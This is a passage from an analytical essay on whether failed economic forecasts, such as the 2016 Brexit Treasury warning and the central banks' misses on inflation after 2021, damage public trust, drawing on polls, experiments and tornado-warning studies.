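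Bloom and colleagues also found that economists' predictions from around the time of the vote averaged a long-term loss of about 4%, close to the 4% to 6% that the researchers estimated for 2021. In a revised summary, they called the forecasts "relatively accurate in the short to medium term" but too optimistic over a decade. This assessment concerns the average of many long-term forecasts, not the Treasury's forecast of a recession. In May 2016, the Treasury predicted a loss of 3.6% or 6% over two years. An earlier study that Bloom and colleagues cite estimated the loss at 1.7% to 2.5% by 2018.

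The Treasury's other report, from April 2016, has held up better. It estimated that a negotiated trade deal, which is what Britain eventually got, would reduce GDP by 4.6% to 7.8% by 2030. Bloom and colleagues' estimate for 2025 already overlaps with that range, and the OBR's estimate is just below it. Coutts and colleagues were right about the recession, but they predicted a minimal loss of output per person by 2030, which is further from both newer estimates than the Treasury's forecast was.

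The Treasury's short-term warning of a recession was a false alarm. It also exaggerated the size of the early loss and got its timing wrong, though it was probably right that there would be a loss. It was clear within a year that no recession had come, but the evidence for the slow loss took almost a decade to gather and depends on a comparison with a hypothetical Britain that stayed in the EU. A forecaster who predicts sudden harm when the harm turns out to be gradual is therefore likely to lose credibility long before the evidence of harm arrives, and may never regain it.

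### Five other failures

Official economists have also failed by not giving a warning. In July 2008, two months before the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the IMF forecast in its *World Economic Outlook Update* that the world economy would grow by 3.9% in 2009. It shrank slightly. Queen Elizabeth II later asked why nobody had noticed the crisis coming. Part of the answer, according to Coutts and colleagues, is that the Bank of England's main model had no banking sector, so its economists could not use it to trace how trouble in the banks would spread. After the crisis, the OBR was also too optimistic, though by much less. It repeatedly expected British productivity to return to its old rate of growth, and repeatedly had to lower its forecasts.

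In 2021, officials saw inflation rising but reassured the public that it would not last. The US Federal Reserve said the rise largely reflected "transitory" factors. In its August 2021 *Monetary Policy Report*, the Bank of England expected inflation to reach about 4% and then fall back towards its 2% target. British inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022, and American inflation peaked at 9.1% in June 2022. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 pushed up energy and food prices, and central bankers can fairly say they could not have forecast it in 2021. But American inflation had already reached 7.5% in January 2022, and Jerome Powell, the Federal Reserve's chair, had dropped the word "transitory" in November 2021. Inflation did eventually fall, so "transitory" was right in a sense, but households were left paying higher prices.

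The Bank of England made the opposite mistake in November 2022. Its *Monetary Policy Report* gave two projections for the economy. In the first, the Bank's interest rate rose as financial markets expected, to a peak of about 5.25%. Output then fell for two years, and unemployment rose to nearly 6.5%. In the second, the rate stayed at 3%, and the recession was shorter and shallower. The Bank's rate-setting committee signalled that it expected a lower peak than markets did, which implied that the first projection was too gloomy. News reports still led with the prospect of the longest recession on record.

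The two-year recession did not come, even though the condition behind the Bank's forecast was met. The rate reached 5.25% in August 2023, just when markets had expected. This weakens the defence the Bank could be expected to make, that journalists had oversimplified another conditional forecast. Output barely grew in 2023 and dipped in the last two quarters, but unemployment stayed below 5%. Gas prices had fallen much faster than the Bank had assumed, which helped households and firms. The Bank was wrong about a long recession and exaggerated how weak the economy would be. It had also published a milder path, but the gloomier one made the headlines. The Bank has since changed how it presents its forecasts.

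After several American banks failed in March 2023, Federal Reserve staff economists also projected a mild recession starting later that year, according to the minutes of that month's meeting. They had withdrawn the projection by July, and the economy grew by more than 2% over the year. The projection was a false alarm, but hardly a warning in the sense used here. The staff wrote it to advise the committee that sets interest rates, the public learned of it three weeks later, and nobody used it to tell Americans what to do. Probably few people outside finance remember it.

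In April 2025 President Trump announced large tariffs on goods from most countries. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* that month cut its forecast of world growth for 2025 from 3.3% to 2.8%, and of American growth from 2.7% to 1.8%. The fund put the chance of an American recession at around 40% but did not predict one. By October it had raised its forecasts to 3.2% for the world and 2.0% for the United States. It had based the April forecasts on the tariffs announced by then, many of which Trump later reduced or postponed. Importers had also rushed to buy goods before the tariffs began, which temporarily supported trade.

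The April forecast for the world therefore overstated the harm, at least for 2025. Falling markets and economists' warnings may also have averted some of the harm by helping persuade Trump to retreat, but this is hard to establish because he had other reasons to negotiate. The forecast for the United States, which imposed the tariffs, changed much less than the one for the world, so the episode was not entirely a false alarm.

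Across the six episodes, officials were too optimistic in 2008 and 2021 and too pessimistic in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2025. Discounting every gloomy official forecast would not correct for these errors, because the two most expensive mistakes were the optimistic ones. These cases also can't show how often official warnings fail, because they were chosen for having failed. A list of recessions that officials predicted correctly would give a different impression.

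### How "Project Fear" outlived the forecast

Of these failures, the 2016 forecast remained an issue in British politics for by far the longest. Campaigners were calling it "Project Fear" before it could be proved wrong. The phrase dates from the campaign before Scotland's 2014 independence referendum, when supporters of independence used it against the other side's warnings. Leave campaigners adopted it in 2016, and the day after the forecast was published, the City A.M. columnist wrote that Project Fear had reached "its zenith". Leave campaigners also drew on earlier failures, including those of 2008, as when Michael Gove told Sky News in June 2016 that people had had enough of experts from organisations with acronyms who kept getting things wrong.

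After the predicted recession did not happen, people began to remember the warnings as more extreme than they had been. On the BBC's *Question Time* in December 2016, an audience member said he was still waiting for his house price to fall by 10%, which was "supposed to happen the day after we leave the EU". Full Fact pointed out that the Treasury had forecast prices 10% to 18% lower after two years than they would otherwise have been. If prices would have risen by about 11% after a vote to remain, the lower figure meant that they would stay roughly the same after a vote to leave. Osborne had made this mistake easy by telling voters that prices would be "hit by at least 10%" by 2018.

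The same man complained about the "punishment budget". Shortly before the vote, Osborne had said that he would need an emergency budget of tax rises and spending cuts if Britain chose to leave. This was a different kind of warning because it described his own future decision, so he could not blame an unlucky assumption when the budget never happened. Bob Kerslake, a former head of the civil service, reviewed the Treasury for the opposition Labour Party in 2017. He concluded that Project Fear and the emergency budget "took their toll on the credibility of the Treasury", according to City A.M.'s *The Treasury needs to rebuild public trust*. Public Finance's *Kerslake calls for Treasury financial management to be bolstered* reported the same finding. Kerslake knew the department well, but this was one insider's judgement in a review commissioned by a rival party.

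In April 2017 Change Britain, a pressure group that had grown out of the Leave campaign, examined 19 claims in the government's Brexit referendum papers and rated two true, three partly true and 14 false or probably false. Its chair, Gisela Stuart, said the analysis showed why voters had been "right to see through their scaremongering", according to HuffPost's *Remain Campaign's Scaremongering Shown To Be False, Change Britain Insists*. Ashworth-Hayes (2017), in *'Project Fear' debate will long outlive Osborne's career*, reassessed the same 19 claims for InFacts, a website that opposed Brexit, and found about two-thirds of them true.

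Ashworth-Hayes agreed with Change Britain that the Treasury had been wrong to say that a vote to leave "would" cause a recession, and accepted that it should have hedged. They differed mostly over claims about the negotiations that nobody could check yet. Change Britain had marked five of these false because ministers had since made hopeful statements. For example, it rejected the Treasury's claim that Britain would almost certainly be unable to complete its exit, its new trade deals and its changes to domestic law within two years, because Theresa May, the new prime minister, had said the task "should not be beyond us". The Treasury was right, since Britain took nearly three years from the start of Article 50 just to leave.

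A score like this depends on which claims the counter picks, and it weights them all equally. Even a perfect count would have missed what mattered in public, because voters mainly heard that there would be a recession, many of them from the Chancellor, rather than all 19 claims. Two or three years later, Jagjit Chadha, then the director of the National Institute, wrote in the New Statesman that the economists had been "broadly right", with output 2% to 3% below where it would have been, and complained that the public had still concluded they were wrong. He also wrote that no serious expert had forecast a bust. That is defensible as a description of the forecast falls of 0.1% a quarter, but not of the way ministers presented them.

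Graham Gudgin, one of the Cambridge critics, said in 2018 that the wrong forecasts had "further damaged the already weak public confidence" in economists. That may be so, but the order of events makes it hard to prove from this case. On 28 June 2016, Paul Johnson, director of the Institute for Fiscal Studies, a research institute, wrote to The Times that many people had not understood or believed economists' warnings. This was five days after the Brexit vote, before any forecast of life after the vote had had time to fail. The World Economic Forum's *What economists didn't know before Brexit* (2016) quotes the letter.

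The recession the Treasury predicted never came, but that can't explain why so many people ignored the warning in June 2016, before the forecast could be tested. It did give people who already distrusted the Treasury a good argument, which politicians used for years. Their repeated use of it doesn't show that it changed the minds of people who had trusted the Treasury, because campaigners would have repeated "Project Fear" just as often if it had persuaded nobody new.

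## Polls of trust in economists, officials and central banks

Opinion polls give little support to critics' claim that the Brexit forecasts damaged public confidence in economists. Trust in economists was no lower in 2020 than in 2016, and trust in civil servants rose for three years after the referendum before it fell. Satisfaction with the Bank of England fell sharply, but prices and interest rates were rising fast at the time, which would have made people unhappy with any central bank.

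### Economists and civil servants

Every year the polling firm Ipsos reads about 1,000 British adults a list of occupations and asks whether they generally trust each one "to tell the truth, or not". It added economists in 2016, after the Brexit referendum. In Ipsos MORI's *Enough of Experts?* (2016), 48% of people trusted economists, compared with 65% for the ordinary person in the street and 68% for hairdressers. In Ipsos MORI's *Veracity Index 2020* (2020), 53% trusted economists. Ipsos' *Veracity Index 2025* (2025) did not include economists, but it did include several related groups.

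| Share who trust them to tell the truth | 2016 | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists | 80% | 82% | 81% |
| Civil servants | 56% | 60% | 52% |
| Economists | 48% | 53% | Not asked |
| Pollsters | 49% | 53% | 45% |
| Government ministers | 20% | 16% | 14% |

The five-point rise for economists is weak evidence that they gained trust. Two polls of this size can differ by four or five points through chance alone. Ipsos also switched from home visits to telephone interviews in 2020 because of pandemic restrictions, and it warned readers to keep this in mind when comparing years. The two polls do make a large fall between 2016 and 2020 unlikely, but they can't rule out an earlier one. Ipsos first asked about economists several months after the vote, so the 48% already reflects any trust they lost during the campaign.

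The series for civil servants is more useful because it started in 1983, when 25% of people trusted them. The figure was 59% in 2015 and 56% in 2016. It rose to 59%, 62% and 65% over the next three years, when the recession the Treasury had forecast did not happen. Civil servants had built the forecast, but probably few people made the connection, because ministers had presented it and the term "civil servants" also covers driving examiners and job centre staff.

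Trust in civil servants fell later, to 60% in 2020 and 52% in 2025. Ipsos's switch to telephone polling may explain some of the first drop, but not the eight points lost since, because it has polled by telephone every year from 2020. Those years included a pandemic, the worst inflation in four decades and several government scandals. The decline began four years after the 2016 forecast, so the forecast is unlikely to have caused it.

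Trust in scientists barely moved. In Ipsos' *Trust* (2019), the firm's research director, Gideon Skinner, advised people to take sweeping statements about a crisis of trust "with a pinch of salt", and the later polls mostly support him.

Ipsos asks whether people tell the truth, but a failed forecast is mainly evidence about competence. Someone who decides after 2016 that economists are honest but can't predict anything would still tell Ipsos that he trusts them. The poll could therefore miss the kind of loss of trust that a false alarm should cause.

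### Leave and Remain voters

A different survey came closer to asking about competence. In September 2019 the market research firm YouGov questioned 1,641 people online for the Dutch bank ING and the Economics Network, a body that supports economics teaching at British universities. Birdi, Lait and Cliffe reported that 51% of Leave voters distrusted economists' opinions on the world economy, compared with 23% of Remain voters. They also reported that 45% of Leave voters and 28% of Remain voters said they had become more sceptical since the referendum. ING (2019) announced the findings under a headline saying that Brexit had harmed trust in economists.

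That headline depends on people's memories of their own opinions. Few people can recall how much they trusted economists three years ago, so they are likely to infer it from how they feel now. For example, when an interviewer mentions the referendum, a Leave voter who never trusted economists might remember the recession that didn't happen, feel that it proved him right, and answer that he has become more sceptical. He would count towards the 45% even though his trust was low in both 2016 and 2019.

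Recalled changes in trust can be checked against polls taken at the start and end of the period. The Ipsos polls show no noticeable drop in trust in economists between 2016 and 2020, although one would be expected if roughly a third of the public had turned against economists since the referendum and few people had moved the other way. The recalled change and the poll results could both be accurate. People may doubt economists' forecasts more than they used to without doubting their honesty, or the people who grew more sceptical may mostly have been those who already distrusted economists. In the second case, the failed forecast would have hardened existing distrust and created little new distrust.

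It would have been better to question the same people before and after the referendum. ING and the Economics Network ran an earlier survey in 2017, with more than 1,700 respondents according to the Economics Network, but they questioned a different group, and the referendum had already taken place. Leave voters' distrust was evident then too, and Ormerod noted in a May 2017 newspaper column, *Economists have lost the public's trust by meddling in politics*, that the problem was worst among them and older people. He blamed both the profession's overwhelming support for Remain and the Treasury's forecast. He also wrote that the Treasury had predicted 500,000 more unemployed "by the end of 2016", although the forecast covered two years. Ormerod is an economist, so it wasn't only laymen who remembered the warning as more extreme than it had been.

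The gap between Leave and Remain voters is more reliable evidence than the recalled change, because it doesn't depend on respondents' memories. But it doesn't show that the forecast caused the distrust, since people who already distrusted economists were probably more inclined to vote Leave when nearly all prominent economists were advising against it. Skinner made a related point in Research Live's *Politicians at bottom of the pile, and falling, in trust index* (2016), saying that Remain and Leave voters had trusted very different people during the campaign.

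Age and education also account for some of the gap. In the 2020 Ipsos poll, 67% of people with a degree trusted economists, compared with 37% of those with no qualifications. Among people over 65, the figure was 35%. Leave voters were older on average and less likely to have a degree, so they would probably have trusted economists less than Remain voters did even without the referendum.

The survey suggests that any loss of trust was partisan. Among Leave voters, 26% believed that economists' comments reflected their political affiliations, twice the share among Remain voters. Only 31% of Leave voters thought that economists relied on verifiable data, compared with 58% of Remain voters. Both groups had seen that the predicted recession did not happen. If they had been judging only the forecasters' skill, their trust should have moved in the same direction and by broadly similar amounts. Voters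 who thought the economists were campaigning could see the failed forecast as further evidence of bad faith, while Remain voters could attribute it to bad luck or to the Bank's interest rate cut.

The 28% of Remain voters who said they had grown more sceptical are the most interesting group in the survey because they had no political reason to turn against economists. Some of them may have been reacting to the failed warnings. But their answers rely on memory as much as the Leave voters' do, and nobody asked them why they had grown more sceptical.

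Trust in civil servants still differs by party. In the 2025 Ipsos poll, 72% of Labour supporters trusted them, compared with 59% of Conservatives and 30% of supporters of Reform UK, the party led by the Leave campaigner Nigel Farage. Labour was in government by then, which probably raised its supporters' figure. The gap was smaller for scientists, whom 93% of Labour supporters and 68% of Reform supporters trusted.

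### Satisfaction with the Bank of England

The survey that the Bank of England has commissioned since 1999, now quarterly, is more frequent than either of these. It asks how satisfied people are with the way the Bank is "doing its job to set interest rates in order to control inflation". Net satisfaction, the percentage satisfied minus the percentage dissatisfied, was between +40 and +50 in the early 2000s, fell to single figures after the financial crisis, and then recovered to between +20 and +30, according to *Trust in central banks*, Ehrmann's 2024 review in the working paper series of the European Central Bank (ECB). The Bank moved the survey from face-to-face interviews to an online panel in May 2020, so older and newer figures are not strictly comparable.

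Satisfaction started to fall in 2021 and turned negative for the first time in 2022. The table compares the August surveys with the official inflation rate for July and with the Bank's interest rate.

| Survey | Net satisfaction | Inflation | Bank's interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | +18 | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| August 2022 | −7 | 10.1% | 1.75% |
| August 2023 | −21 | 6.8% | 5.25% |
| August 2024 | +4 | 2.2% | 5% |

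Public satisfaction with the Bank of England was at its low point in 2023, when 19% of people were satisfied and 40% were dissatisfied. The satisfaction figures come from the Bank of England (2021), Euronews (2022), Gulliver-Needham's *Public satisfaction with Bank of England falls to record low*, and Zawya.

Since then satisfaction has hovered around zero. It reached +6 in May 2025, according to the Bank of England (2025), and fell to −1 that November, according to Alliance News' *Consumers expect UK inflation rate to slow in 2026* (2025). The Bank of England (2026) put it at +2 in February 2026 and −2 in May. The sample is only a little over 2,000 people, so changes of less than about five points between surveys may be chance. The fall since February 2021, when the score was +25, is much too large to be chance. Five years after the inflation began, the Bank's score was still more than 20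 points lower.

Current inflation can't fully explain the changes in satisfaction. Inflation was much lower in August 2023 than a year earlier, but satisfaction had dropped by another 14 points. In July 2024 inflation was about the same as in July 2021, but satisfaction in the August survey was 14 points lower than in 2021. Interest rates help to explain the 2023 drop. The Bank had tripled its rate in the year to August 2023, and that month's interviews began the day after the last increase. The August 2024 interviews began the day after a cut. Since the question asks about interest rates, a homeowner with an expensive new mortgage could answer "very dissatisfied" while trusting the Bank's forecasts.

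The remaining gap between 2021 and 2024 could be lost trust. But people could also have stayed dissatisfied because prices had stopped rising quickly without coming back down, or because borrowing still cost far more than in 2021. The Bank's policymakers also disagree about how to interpret answers to the survey's questions on future inflation. According to bbc.bm, some see higher expectations as a knee-jerk reaction to recent inflation, while others think people may be losing confidence in the Bank's willingness to bring inflation back to target.

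### Trust in the European Central Bank

The ECB also failed to foresee the inflation, which peaked at a similar level in the euro area. But the main European survey, the Eurobarometer, showed no collapse in trust like the British one. The European Commission runs it at least twice a year in every member state and asks people whether they tend to trust the ECB. Net trust was between +20 and +30 in the bank's first decade. It fell to about −20 during the financial and debt crises, then recovered slowly and only in part. Ehrmann notes that the inflation surge of the early 2020s hardly seems to have affected net trust.

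Trust in the ECB did fall in the bank's own consumer survey, where people rate their trust from 0 to 10, and in a Dutch survey. Ehrmann suggests that wording and answer options may explain some of the difference from the Eurobarometer. Someone whose trust falls from 8 to 6 would still answer in the Eurobarometer that they tend to trust the bank.

The questions asked alongside the one on the ECB may matter even more. The Eurobarometer also asks about the European Union, the Commission and the Parliament, and many people give the same answer for all four. That share rose from 28% in the survey's first six years of asking about the ECB to about 59% in 2022 and 2023. Their answers may reflect their opinion of the EU more than anything the bank has done. Ehrmann cautions that some of the agreement is probably real and some is an artefact of asking the questions together. Either way, a poll that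 lists a central bank among political institutions will be slow to show the effect of a forecasting failure. The British question names inflation and interest rates, so the answers reflect discontent about both very quickly, whoever was to blame.

### Forecast errors or high prices

After 2021 people experienced the failed forecast and the high prices together, and satisfaction scores don't separate the effects of the two. A household that had heard the Bank predict 4% inflation and then saw 11% had reason to be unhappy about both the error and the prices. If the Bank had correctly predicted 11%, its forecasters would have earned some respect, but people would still have been paying more for food.

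Most of the studies in Ehrmann's review cannot separate the effect of failed forecasts on trust from the effect of economic conditions. Bursian and Fürth found that trust in the ECB rose with economic growth and fell as unemployment rose, though neither is the ECB's main job. After they controlled for such conditions, the gap between inflation and its target made no difference. But their data ended in 2010, before inflation had strayed very far from the target, and Ehrmann thinks the analysis needs updating. Guillochon and ter Ellen found that inflation does start to affect trust once it is high enough to worry people. Van der Cruijsen, van Rooij and de Haan, who ran the Dutch survey, found that most respondents thought the government was responsible for stable prices, and that trust in politics fell as well. All three studies relate trust to economic conditions, but none measures what people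 knew about the forecasts.

McMahon and Rholes come closest to separating the effect of forecast errors from the effect of inflation itself, because they used an experiment. According to Ehrmann, they showed that a central bank's past forecast errors reduce its credibility and that good communication can make up for part of the loss. Their result makes it plausible that forecast errors contributed to the decline in trust after 2021, but it doesn't show how much.

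When a central bank predicts a recession that doesn't come, the forecast is wrong but people are better off than they expected. The Bank of England forecast a two-year recession in November 2022, and by August 2024 it clearly had not happened. Satisfaction with the Bank rose by 25 points in the year before that month's survey. The Treasury's false alarm of 2016 did not visibly reduce trust in economists or civil servants either. This suggests that people mind a false alarm about the economy much less than a missed event that makes them poorer, although falling inflation could have hidden a smaller loss of satisfaction from the Bank's recession forecast.

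### What a trend needs to be compared with

To measure a cry-wolf effect, researchers need to know how much people would have trusted the source without the false alarm, and the source's own trust trend doesn't show this. For example, trust in a treasury might fall from 60% to 50% in the year after a bad forecast, while trust in ministries that made no forecasts falls from 55% to 47%. If trust in the treasury would otherwise have fallen by the same 8 points, the forecast caused only 2 points of the drop, though someone who looked at the treasury alone would attribute all 10 to it.

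The Ipsos polls allow a crude version of this calculation. Between 2016 and 2020, trust in economists rose by five points, while trust in scientists, who had not made the Brexit forecasts, rose by two. The three-point difference is well within the margin of error. Scientists are also a doubtful comparison, because trust in them may have changed for unrelated reasons during the first year of the pandemic.

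A comparison for the central banks is even harder to find. The ideal would be a country with the same inflation whose central bank had predicted it, but Ehrmann describes large and persistent underestimates as common among central banks at the time. Comparing Leave and Remain voters doesn't work either, because both groups knew about the failed forecast. A pollster could compare people who remember a particular warning with people who don't, but those who still remember a forecast from 2016 are likely to follow politics closely or hold a grudge about the forecast, so the two groups would have differed before it failed.

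## Experiments and weather studies on sources that have been wrong

Unlike pollsters, experimenters can randomly assign people to see different track records, so a large difference between the groups almost certainly comes from the record. These experiments show that a source loses credibility when it is wrong, and that the size of the loss depends heavily on when the error occurred. Studies of real storm warnings are less controlled, and their findings conflict on whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings.

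### A central bank with an invented record

In *Building Central Bank Credibility*, McMahon and Rholes (2024) paid Americans recruited online to forecast inflation. Each participant first saw a central bank's inflation forecasts for 12 quarters next to actual inflation. The quarters appeared one at a time, a second apart, so nobody could skip ahead. The participant then forecast inflation for the thirteenth quarter, saw the bank's forecast for it, and could revise. A forecast's score halved with every percentage point of error, so participants had a reason to use the bank's forecast if they thought it was accurate.

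The revision measures the bank's credibility directly, as the share of the gap between the two forecasts that the participant closes.

In the first experiment, 528 people each judged one of five banks that differed only in the size of their errors.

| Bank's average error (percentage points) | Credibility |
|---|---|
| 0.13 | 71% |
| 0.36 | 58% |
| 0.60 | 58% |
| 0.83 | 60% |
| 1.71 | 47% |

People moved furthest toward the forecast of the most accurate bank, consistent with Bayes' rule, but credibility fell much less with error than the rule implies. Average error more than doubled across the three middle banks, while credibility hardly changed. The worst bank's errors were 13 times as large as the best bank's, yet people still moved almost halfway to its forecast, and the difference in credibility between the worst and second-best banks could be due to chance.

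Someone unsure where inflation is heading should rely heavily on a forecaster with a good record. In this experiment, though, unsure participants moved no further toward the bank's forecast than confident ones did. McMahon and Rholes suspect that people overrated their own guesses, which would partly explain why they trusted the most precise banks less than the banks' records justified.

The second experiment varied the timing of the errors. Each of 516 people saw three banks, each with an average error of 0.83 points over the three years. The first bank's errors were steady. The second bank's average error fell from 1.71 points in the first year to 0.65 in the second and 0.13 in the third. The third bank had the same errors in reverse order. A participant who gave all 12 quarters equal weight would have found the three banks equally credible.

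The steady bank got 59%, the improving bank 64% and the worsening bank 11%. The difference between the first two could be chance. Compared with the equal-weight benchmark, the penalty for getting worse was about five times the bonus for getting better. McMahon and Rholes also estimated that people gave the latest four quarters about 68% of the weight after an improvement and 98% after a deterioration, so after one bad year they gave almost no weight to the two better years before it.

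The 11% looks even stranger next to the first experiment, where a bank with errors of 1.71 points in all three years kept a credibility of 47%. The deteriorating bank's error was just as large in its last year and much smaller in the other two. People seem to have punished the change more than the error. Some may have sensibly guessed that something had gone wrong at the bank, but then a bank that had visibly fixed its problems should have gained as much credibility as this one lost.

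The pattern held when McMahon and Rholes asked 504 people about average inflation over the next three years, and again when they reversed the direction of the errors for another 518. A bank lost credibility in much the same way whether it had predicted too much inflation or too little. In polls from the past decade, by contrast, people seemed to mind a false alarm about the economy much less than inflation that nobody had warned them about. High inflation made nobody poorer in the experiment, and participants judged only the forecaster's skill. This difference supports the suspicion that satisfaction with the Bank of England collapsed after 2021 more because of prices than because of forecasts.

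Financial markets offer a rough check outside the laboratory. McMahon and Rholes examined 72 quarterly Bank of England inflation reports published between 1997 and 2015. Yields on British government bonds moved more in the 24 hours around a report if the Bank's recent forecasts had been better than its average. The effect was clear only when forecasts had been better than average for two or three quarters in a row, and just 29 reports followed a run of three. An earlier study by Hubert found that forecasting performance did not explain central banks' influence on private forecasters, so the market evidence is only suggestive.

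### Explaining a bad year

McMahon and Rholes tested whether a short message could restore trust in the bank with the worst recent record, the one that had fallen to 11%. They gave each participant the bank's forecast and one of six messages, and analysed the responses of 679 people. A control group read only a general paragraph describing what the bank does and saying that forecasts are never perfect. The other five groups read the same paragraph, an admission that the bank had underpredicted inflation over the past year, and its best guess that inflation would fall next quarter. For four of these groups, the message also gave a cause for the errors and compared the bank with other forecasters.

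| Message added to the general paragraph | Gain in credibility over the control group |
|---|---|
| Admission and outlook only | 30 points |
| Pandemic to blame, bank more accurate than others | 28 points |
| Pandemic to blame, bank less accurate than others | 23 points |
| Bank's own interest rates to blame, bank more accurate than others | 21 points |
| Bank's own interest rates to blame, bank less accurate than others | 21 points |

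All five messages helped, and the differences between them are small enough that they could be due to chance. The shortest did at least as well as the rest, so there is no sign that giving a reason added anything. McMahon and Rholes write in their introduction that admitting to a worse record than other forecasters eliminated the gain, but in their estimates the two groups that read such an admission still gained 21 and 23 points.

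The gains of 21 to 30 points probably overstate how well the messages worked. The control group read only a general paragraph saying that forecasts are never perfect, and they moved less towards the bank's forecast than people who read no text at all. That paragraph may have been worse than saying nothing, so part of the gains probably only offset its effect. The study also can't separate the effect of admitting the error from the effect of repeating the forecast in words, because every successful message did both.

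### Trust in a real central bank

Most people already have some view of a real central bank, unlike a fictional one in an experiment. *Better than Perceived?* (Bulutay, 2024) used the monthly household survey of the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, to study opinions of the ECB's record. In September 2022, when euro area inflation had passed 9%, some respondents estimated how far the ECB's inflation forecasts had missed on average between 2001 and 2021. Only 13.5% chose the right answer, which was less than one percentage point. About 21% chose three points or more, although the ECB's largest miss in those years was 2.3 points.

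Respondents who learned the true figure for the ECB's accuracy trusted it slightly more than those who saw only its latest forecast. The gain was about a twentieth of a standard deviation, and it had disappeared when the survey questioned many of the same people a month later. The information had a clearer effect on beliefs about inflation, but only among people who had to guess the ECB's accuracy before reading the true figure. They moved closer to the ECB's forecast and became less uncertain than people who had seen only the forecast.

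The survey asked about the ECB's record only up to 2021, just before some of its largest misses, but a respondent facing 9% inflation could easily have been thinking of the past year. If Germans weigh a bad year as heavily as McMahon and Rholes's participants did, some of their apparent ignorance of the ECB's record is a harsh judgement of its most recent part.

A year later Bulutay ran a second survey and analysed 3,643 responses. This time respondents forecast inflation in 2023 and guessed what the ECB had forecast. For 62%, the guess was lower than their own forecast, so they thought the ECB had been too optimistic. They trusted it about a quarter of a standard deviation less than people who thought its forecast was exactly right. The 19% who thought its forecast was too high trusted it no less. These results fit the polls, unlike the result for the invented bank. But they show only a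 correlation, and people who already distrust a bank may assume that it plays down inflation.

Telling people the ECB's actual forecast, 6.3%, raised their trust a little, but also telling them the current inflation rate, 5.3%, cancelled the gain. People may have realized from the second figure that the forecast was too high, so correcting their false belief about the ECB may also have revealed a real error.

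### Projections that people can use

The kind of forecast also matters. In *Coordinating expectations through central bank projections*, Mokhtarzadeh and Petersen (2020) put 168 Canadian students into 24 groups of seven. Each group forecast inflation and the output gap (the difference between output and its normal level) for two rounds of 30 periods, and the group's median forecasts fed back into a simulated economy. Some groups also saw projections from an automated central bank.

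When the bank published only its expected interest rates, students had to work out for themselves what these implied for inflation. Only 13% of their inflation forecasts were within 0.05 points of the bank's implied figure, and students used the projection less after the bank had made larger errors. When the bank published its inflation and output projections directly, 38% of the inflation forecasts were that close, and past errors had no clear effect on how much students used the projections.

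Simplicity can't be the whole reason. In a third version, the bank also published inflation and output directly, but calculated them on the assumption that people extrapolate from the past. Students used these projections at least as often and still lost faith in them after large errors. The inflation errors in that version averaged 0.56 points, compared with 0.24 in the version where the bank kept its credibility, which had the smallest errors.

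### Advisers who were sure and wrong

For *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007), Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues asked people to act as jurors and compare two witnesses. At first the jurors found the more confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had got a detail wrong, they gave more credence to the witness who had been unsure of that detail.

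Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap Talk and Credibility*, also found that confident advisers lost credibility when they turned out wrong, but only if people could easily see the results. When information about accuracy was missing or cost money, confident advisers had more influence whether they were right or not. People were also less willing to pay to see a confident adviser's record. By this logic, someone who gives a confident warning about the 2040s may gain influence from that confidence for years, because nobody can check the forecast yet.

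### Crying wolf in the laboratory

Unlike an inflation forecast, which misses by degrees, a false alarm is simply wrong. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) studied false alarms with a game about icy roads. Each of 354 University of Washington students played a manager who decided whether to salt a town's roads on each of 60 winter nights. Salting cost $1,000. Not salting cost nothing unless the temperature fell below freezing, when the penalty was $5,000. Salting therefore had the lower expected cost whenever the chance of freezing was above 20%.

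Most of the students saw a temperature forecast and advice from a computer aid. LeClerc and Joslyn varied how cautious the aid was, so it recommended salting at a 10% chance of frost for some students and only at 20%, 30% or 40% for others. All of them faced the same weather, with frost on 18 of the 60 nights. Compliance in the table compares the choices of students who got advice with those of students who didn't, so a score of 1 means the aid made no difference.

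| Aid recommends salting at | Nights with a warning | False alarms | Frosts without a warning | Total cost of obeying the aid | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | $56,000 | 2.3 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | $55,000 | 2.6 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | $60,000 | 2.7 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | $70,000 | 2.8 | 1.00 |

Students showed a cry-wolf effect: they trusted the aid less when it gave more false alarms, and they largely ignored the most cautious one. But their trust was a poor guide to the quality of the advice. They gave the highest ratings to the aid that advised salting only at a 40% chance, although obeying it would have cost $15,000 more than obeying the 20% aid. Even salting every night, at $60,000, would have cost less than obeying the 40% aid. Students credited the strictest aid for its few false alarms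 but didn't follow it.

The game also tested Roulston and Smith's model-based proposal that forecasters can win back compliance by warning only at higher probabilities. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% did not significantly change compliance or decision quality, but adding the probability of frost to the advice improved both. LeClerc and Joslyn described the cry-wolf effect as significant but moderate in size, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. Even the least alarmist aid was wrong in more than half of its warnings, so the experiment doesn't show how people treat a source that rarely gives false alarms.

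In an earlier version of the game, trust was slow to recover after bad forecasts. Students who saw fairly accurate forecasts from the start rated their trust in them at 2.86 out of 5. Other students first saw a run of forecasts with twice the error and rated their trust in those at 2.02. When they then saw the same fairly accurate forecasts as the first group, their rating rose only to 2.36. This matches the lopsided result of McMahon and Rholes, who used a different task and a different kind of forecast.

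### Tornadoes and hurricanes

The US National Weather Service issues a tornado warning when a tornado has formed or seems about to, and advises people to take shelter at once. It counts the warning as a false alarm if no tornado touches down in the warned area before the warning expires. About three in four warnings are false alarms. The share varies by region, and researchers have used this variation to look for a cry-wolf effect.

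Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that American tornadoes from 1986 onwards killed and injured more people in areas where a high share of recent tornado warnings had been false alarms. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, put the increase in casualties at 29% to 40%, but they don't say how much higher the share of false alarms has to be, so the figure is hard to apply.

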